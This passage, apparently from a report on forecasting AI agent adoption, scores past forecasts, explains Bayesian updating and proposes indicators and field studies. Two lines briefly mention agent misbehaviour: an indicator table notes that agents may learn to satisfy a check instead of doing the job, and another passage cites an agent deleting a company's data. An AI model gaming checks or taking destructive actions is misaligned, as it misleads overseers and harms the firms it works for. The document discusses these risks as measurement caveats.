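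Part of the disagreement is about the speed of progress. The same panel predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. In the worked example, the 80% horizon passes eight hours between February and April 2027, at either doubling time. Differences in definitions or adoption lags can't explain the three-year gap between the median expert and the worked example, because both are predicting a benchmark result.

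## What evidence would support or undermine an adoption timeline?

Some forecasts about agents can already be checked against what happened. They show how such forecasts go wrong, but there are too few to reveal a consistent bias.

### Forecasts that can be checked

Cotra posted forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in January and revised the main one in March. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people, most with some AI experience, predicted AI progress in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's scenario with what happened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. In mid-2025, Gartner, a technology advisory firm, made two forecasts about agents, and OpenAI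 set itself a public goal that autumn.

The table treats AI companies' revenue as a rough measure of adoption.

| Forecast | Kind | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | Capability | 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Capability | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too high so far |
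| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Capability | About one day by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too low |
| Epoch AI's survey, winter 2024–25 | Capability | 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | 80.9% and 82% | One too high, one too low |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Capability | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Capability | An automated research intern by September 2026 | Achieved, by OpenAI's own measurements | None, if OpenAI is right |
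| Epoch AI's survey, winter 2024–25 | Adoption | Three AI companies earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Adoption | The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
| Altman, January 2025 | Adoption | Agents may change companies' output in 2025 | They did in programming, but little elsewhere | Mostly too high |
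| Gartner, August 2025 | Adoption | 40% of business applications include task-specific agents by the end of 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Adoption | Firms cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 | Not yet due | Unknown |

When Cotra made her January forecast, the longest measured time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. She set her median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and her 80th percentile at about 40. Seven weeks later, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra considered 24 hours by December implausibly low.

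If the best horizon was 40 hours in November and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 50 hours at the end of the year. The January median would then be too low by a factor of two, and the March guess too high by at least as much. She was right to raise her forecast but apparently raised it too far. Neither error is strong evidence that she forecasts poorly, because a well-calibrated forecaster should see an outcome above their 80th percentile one time in five, and METR's estimates for the strongest models could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

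Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten of Cotra's other predictions, one easier and one harder task in each of five areas. By mid-August, AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Claude Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But Cotra found no clear case of an agent organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and agents were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics far ahead and logistics roughly on schedule.

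She chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. The wedding is the closest to the open-ended work that people would most like to delegate. The birthday party illustrates the difference between capability and adoption. An agent might already be able to organise one with enough setup, but few parents would think that worth the trouble.

The survey's respondents forecast benchmark results well. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems. They underestimated progress by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and by about 13 on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

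The survey respondents' biggest mistake was about revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains some of the error. But even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling in a year would have brought revenue to only $19.2 billion, and it actually grew about 4.8-fold.

AI Futures Project checks its AI 2027 scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the pace the scenario predicted. In early 2026, it estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development the scenario expected in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. By August, the group had raised its estimate to 70–90%. Some of the rise may come from a change of method, because the group had dropped its old benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench,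 which had missed by a large margin.

The scenario faces a harder test this month. To match the scenario's speed, the 80% horizon would have to reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026. If the best 80% horizon is now about eight hours, as METR's earlier results suggest, it needs roughly four more doublings, which would take about 14 months at the recent rate.

The scenario did better on adoption. It predicted that in mid-2025 agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents began to transform programming. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent did struggle after its release that July, whereas Claude Code's use grew more than tenfold in three months. Altman's forecast was right about programming, where agents did join the workforce, but Epoch AI still described AI's economic effects as muted in February 2026. His forecast is hard to prove wrong because he wrote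 only about what "may" happen.

Gartner's forecast that the share of applications with agents will rise from under 5% in 2025 is about access to agents rather than use of them. A firm's accounting software might include an agent that nobody at the firm has opened. The forecast about cancellations is little help in judging the speed of adoption, because a firm that starts ten projects, cancels four and relies on the other six is adopting quickly. Both forecasts could be right whether agents do little work or a great deal.

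OpenAI's goal of building an intern-level AI researcher is the clearest example of a forecaster judging its own forecast. The Information reported in 2025 that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected AI to reach that level by the following September. OpenAI later declared success based on its own measurements and its own definition, which set no minimum success rate. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) likewise reports that the company met the goal by its own metrics. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be more informative if the company publishes the test in advance.

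### Did forecasters underrate capability and overrate adoption?

In the table, capability forecasts missed in both directions, and adoption forecasts based on revenue were too low. This doesn't support the common claim that AI forecasters underestimate what models will be able to do and overestimate how quickly people will use them. Cotra's predictions for 2025 also contradict that claim. She overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and she predicted $17 billion of revenue when the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

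Revenue may overstate adoption, because a few heavy users can drive most revenue growth. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. Altman's forecast, which was about the output of companies in general, is the one that erred high. So forecasters might underestimate spending and still overestimate how many people will change the way they work.

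This sample can't show whether adoption forecasts tend to err high or low. Counting Cotra's own revenue forecast separately, three of the four adoption forecasts with a clear error were too low, but four tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly five times in eight. The forecasts also aren't independent, since Cotra took part in the survey and all of them concern the same boom. If 70% of adoption forecasts erred high, a study would need nearly 50 independent forecasts to have a good chance of detecting it.

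The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But the hit rate doesn't show whether the missed forecasts predicted too much change or too little. To use this record to judge an adoption timeline, someone would have to separate the adoption forecasts from the capability forecasts and record the direction of each error.

A forecast that keeps moving in the same direction is another sign of bias. According to a two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on AI progress, experts' median date for artificial general intelligence moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. If those experts had been unbiased throughout, they should have been about as likely to move the date later as earlier. However, the definitions behind these dates vary, and the AI Futures Project's dates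 moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026.

### How much should an observation count?

An observation supports a fast timeline only if it is likelier under a fast timeline than under a slow one. Let "fast" mean that firms routinely give agents month-long tasks by the end of 2030, and let "slow" mean that this happens later or never. For an observation E, Bayes' rule gives

odds of fast after E = odds of fast before E × P(E | fast) / P(E | slow)

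The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster gives the fast timeline a 40% chance, so the odds are 40 to 60, or two-thirds. The forecaster also thinks agents have a 60% chance of completing 80% of some firm's two-to-four-hour tasks unaided by the end of 2027 under the fast timeline, and a 20% chance under the slow one. If they do, the likelihood ratio is 3, the odds rise from two-thirds to two, and the probability of the fast timeline rises to 67%.

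The forecaster also has to lower the probability of the fast timeline if agents miss the target. A miss is half as likely under the fast timeline (40%) as under the slow one (80%), so the probability falls to 25%. The average of the probabilities after a hit and after a miss, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals the original 40% (0.36 × 67% + 0.64 × 25%). It is therefore a mistake to raise the probability after a hit but leave it unchanged after a miss.

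| Observation | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Likelihood ratio | A 40% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the 80% target | 60% | 20% | 3 | 67% |
| Agents miss the 80% target | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Another benchmark saturates | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 41% |
| An agent deletes some company's data | 98% | 99% | 0.99 | 40% |

These probabilities are illustrative. A lot of news should barely change a forecast because it reports events that, like those in the last two rows, will almost certainly happen on either timeline.

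Evidence about capability also loses force when the question is adoption. Suppose METR's November results are three times as likely if horizons double every four months as they are if horizons double every seven. Suppose also that the quicker doubling has an 80% chance if adoption will be fast and a 50% chance if it will be slow, since firms can be slow to use even very good agents. The likelihood ratio for fast adoption is then

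(0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.3

A result that triples the odds of rapid progress raises the chance of fast adoption only from 40% to 46%.

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only when the observations are independent, given the timeline. In August, AI Futures Project used time horizons, AI's effect on programmers' speed, and revenue to make three estimates of when AI would automate coding. The dates were similar, which made Daniel Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs to all three estimates, and the group acknowledges that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. The estimates' agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

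Forecasters should also write down these probabilities before the evidence arrives, because afterwards either side can easily decide that it expected the result all along. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes Anthropic for predicting powerful AI by that date without precise definitions or intermediate predictions. It gives the prediction around a 6% chance of coming true and describes what would have to happen along the way. Adoption forecasters should do the same. Someone who expects month-long delegation by 2030, for example, should be able to say what must be true by the end of 2027.

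### Which indicators to watch

The thresholds in this table are judgment calls, and each is a target for the end of 2028 unless the table gives another date.

| Indicator | Present value | Would favour fast | Would favour slow | Main way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success on delegated tasks | 46% on tasks of 2–4 hours and 35% on tasks of 4–8 hours (OpenAI, October 2026) | 80% on tasks of 4–8 hours | Below 80% even on one-hour tasks | People stop delegating the tasks that agents fail |
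| Interventions per task | At least one in over half of successful 4–8-hour tasks (OpenAI, 2026) | At least one in fewer than a fifth | Still at least one in half | People intervene less because they have stopped looking |
| Improvement with memory on against off | At best a quarter of the available gain, with mid-2026 systems | Over half, on ordinary work | Still about a quarter | Agents learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the job |
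| Cost of checking | Mostly unknown; one estimate is an hour for seven hours' work | Under 5% of the time the work would take by hand | No fall, or a rise | Checking gets cheaper because it gets careless |
| Contracts in which suppliers accept liability | Unknown | Suppliers cover customers' losses at ordinary prices | Suppliers refund only their fees | Exclusions leave out the likeliest failures |
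| Renewals and withdrawals | Unknown; a few reported reversals | Most firms renew at full price and delegate more | Many firms leave when discounts end | Agents come in software bundles that firms renew anyway |
| Official statistics on use | 19.8% of US businesses use any kind of AI (May 2026) | Regular use of agents doubles yearly in several industries | AI use grows, but agents stay concentrated in software | The question covers chatbots |
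| Official productivity statistics | No clear effect yet | Faster growth in industries that use agents most | No difference between heavy and light users | Booms, data revisions and long delays |
| AI companies' revenue | $30.4 billion a year for three companies (December 2025) | $110 billion or more in December 2026 | Growth soon falls below twofold a year | A few heavy users supply most of the growth |
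| Deliberate slowdowns | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in summer 2026 | Pauses stay short and rare | Long pauses or a licensing law | Companies move the computing power to other models |

The first two indicators are most useful together with the cost of checking. If unassisted success rises and interventions fall while people check as carefully as before, agents have improved. If people also check less, the same figures could mean that nobody is catching the mistakes. A firm can find out which is happening by thoroughly checking a random sample of finished tasks.

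Liability contracts are valuable evidence of an agent's reliability because the supplier loses money if its claims are false. Suppose a supplier charges $60 to process a batch of invoices, spends $10 running the agent and promises to cover any loss from a bad payment. If the average loss is $5,000, the supplier breaks even when one batch in 100 leads to a claim. A supplier that expected five claims in 100 would lose an average of $200 per batch. Such a contract at that price would be much better evidence than an advertised success rate. A young company might still accept the losses to win customers, so contracts that last several years are stronger evidence.

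Contract renewals are also useful evidence, because the customer has seen the agent's work and is paying again. The most informative renewals come from firms outside software that got no discount on their first contract. Cancellations should be compared with those of ordinary software projects, since firms abandon many of those too.

Official statistics come out more slowly but are harder to game. They would be much more useful if the surveys behind them included a question about agents, such as how many hours of work a business assigned to agents last week. Productivity will probably be the last measure to change, as it was with computers, and even a large effect in programming would be small in national figures, so flat productivity in 2028 would be only weak evidence for a slow timeline. A clear rise in productivity in the industries that use agents most would be good evidence for a fast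 timeline.

The indicator on deliberate slowdowns is easy to misread because companies can shift work to other models. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power it gave to that class of models fell by 59% in a week, but OpenAI found that growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. A longer slowdown is possible. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how well companies can monitor their models, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

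The table omits time horizons because they may become less informative as they grow. Cotra argues that few tasks inherently take a year. Most large software projects are collections of shorter tasks, so agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Better evidence would be a team of agents finishing a project of several months for a real customer, with no person dividing up the work.

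### Evidence that should change a forecast very little

Saturated benchmarks are weak evidence for fast adoption because models have beaten one benchmark after another without large economic effects. After models quickly matched the experts on GDPval, Epoch AI concluded that the benchmark was failing as an early indicator of automation. Saturation does show that models can answer a certain kind of test question, but few people who expect slow adoption now doubt that.

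Demonstrations show that something is possible, but not how often it works. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, software that would take people weeks or months. These projects are impressive, but they had unusually exact specifications. The public also seldom learns how many attempts failed. If an agent succeeds at a project once in 100 attempts and 200 teams each try it once, there is an 87% chance that at least one team will have a success to publicise.

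The same arithmetic applies to failures. If agents do a million tasks a week and one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, there will be 100 serious failures a week for journalists to find. One report of an agent deleting a database is therefore weak evidence that adoption will be slow. It is stronger evidence if the incident leads insurers to withdraw cover or other firms to cancel contracts, because those responses affect adoption directly.

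Vendors' surveys are less reliable because of how vendors choose respondents and how loosely they define terms. Vendors also tend to publish surveys when the results help sales, so encouraging results are likely whether adoption is fast or slow.

Surveys of a company's own staff need similar caution. AI Futures Project cites Anthropic surveys in which the reported effect of AI on coding speed rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in about seven months. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The group argues that a constant tendency to exaggerate wouldn't create such a steep rise. That is reasonable, but the surveys had different respondents and used different types of average, so the bias may not have been constant.

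### Two studies worth running

The first study would measure whether agents are getting better at real work. Epoch AI's informal test of a staff member's own work is a small model for it. The staff member also recorded the chance that AI would do each task to his satisfaction by the end of 2026: 10% for rebuilding a website, 5% for writing an article and 10% for publishing one. He suggested that people in other fields do the same. A larger version could work like this:

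1. Recruit 30 organisations in fields such as software, accounting, law, customer service and research. From each, draw 20 tasks at random from everything the staff did in the past month, including tasks that nobody would have given to an agent. Lengths should range from a few minutes to a working week.
2. Have a second employee do each task again. At an average of eight hours, the 600 tasks would take 4,800 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work.
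3. Give the tasks to the best available agents every six months for two years, without any help. Keep the tasks private and add some new ones each round, in case the old ones leak into training data.
4. Ask reviewers from the same organisation whether they would use each result, without telling them whether a person or an agent produced it. Record how long each review takes.

This design prevents people from choosing tasks that suit agents, and the second employee's results show how many tasks are impossible or badly described. Tasks from the same organisation will resemble one another, so 600 tasks might be only as informative as about 200 independent ones. That is still enough to measure an overall success rate to within about seven percentage points.

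Forecasters can state what they expect in advance. If the 80% horizon on this work starts at ten minutes, as in the worked forecast, after two years it would be about 17 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, but less than two hours if it doubled every seven months. A result below two hours would be strong evidence against adoption of month-long delegation by 2030, while one above 17 hours would be evidence against slow timelines that depend on agents staying unreliable at real work.

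It would not count much against the view that capable agents will spread slowly. The second study would test that view by measuring the adoption lag. Researchers would recruit 240 accounting firms that don't yet use agents, offer them all the same agent, and randomly assign each firm to one of four groups.

| | Agent keeps notes and skills between sessions | Agent starts each session afresh |
|---|---|---|
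| Help with integration and training | 60 firms | 60 firms |
| Subscription only | 60 firms | 60 firms |

The researchers would follow the firms for 18 months and give them each new model as it came out. The main outcome would be the share of bookkeeping hours that firms hand to the agent. The researchers would also record interventions, checking time, the cost of mistakes and how quickly firms close their monthly accounts. The agent would be free for the first year, after which every firm would have to decide whether to pay full price.

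Each comparison (help against no help, and memory against no memory) would have 120 firms on each side. If the share of hours delegated typically varied by about 15 percentage points between firms, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of five or six points. Assigning whole firms also avoids the problem METR had when developers withheld tasks from its trial.

The slow view would be less plausible if firms that received help delegated more than 20% of their bookkeeping hours within a year, their mistakes cost no more than before, and most of them renewed at full price. It would be even less plausible if agents did most of the integration themselves. The fast view would be less plausible if firms still delegated less than 5% after 18 months, even though the first study showed that the agents could do the work. A large gain from memory would suggest that agents' limited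 ability to learn on the job is holding adoption back.

Firms that volunteer would probably be keener than average to adopt agents, and accounting firms face fewer restrictions than banks or hospitals. Slow uptake in this study would therefore be strong evidence against a fast timeline for the whole economy, while quick uptake would be weaker evidence against a slow one.
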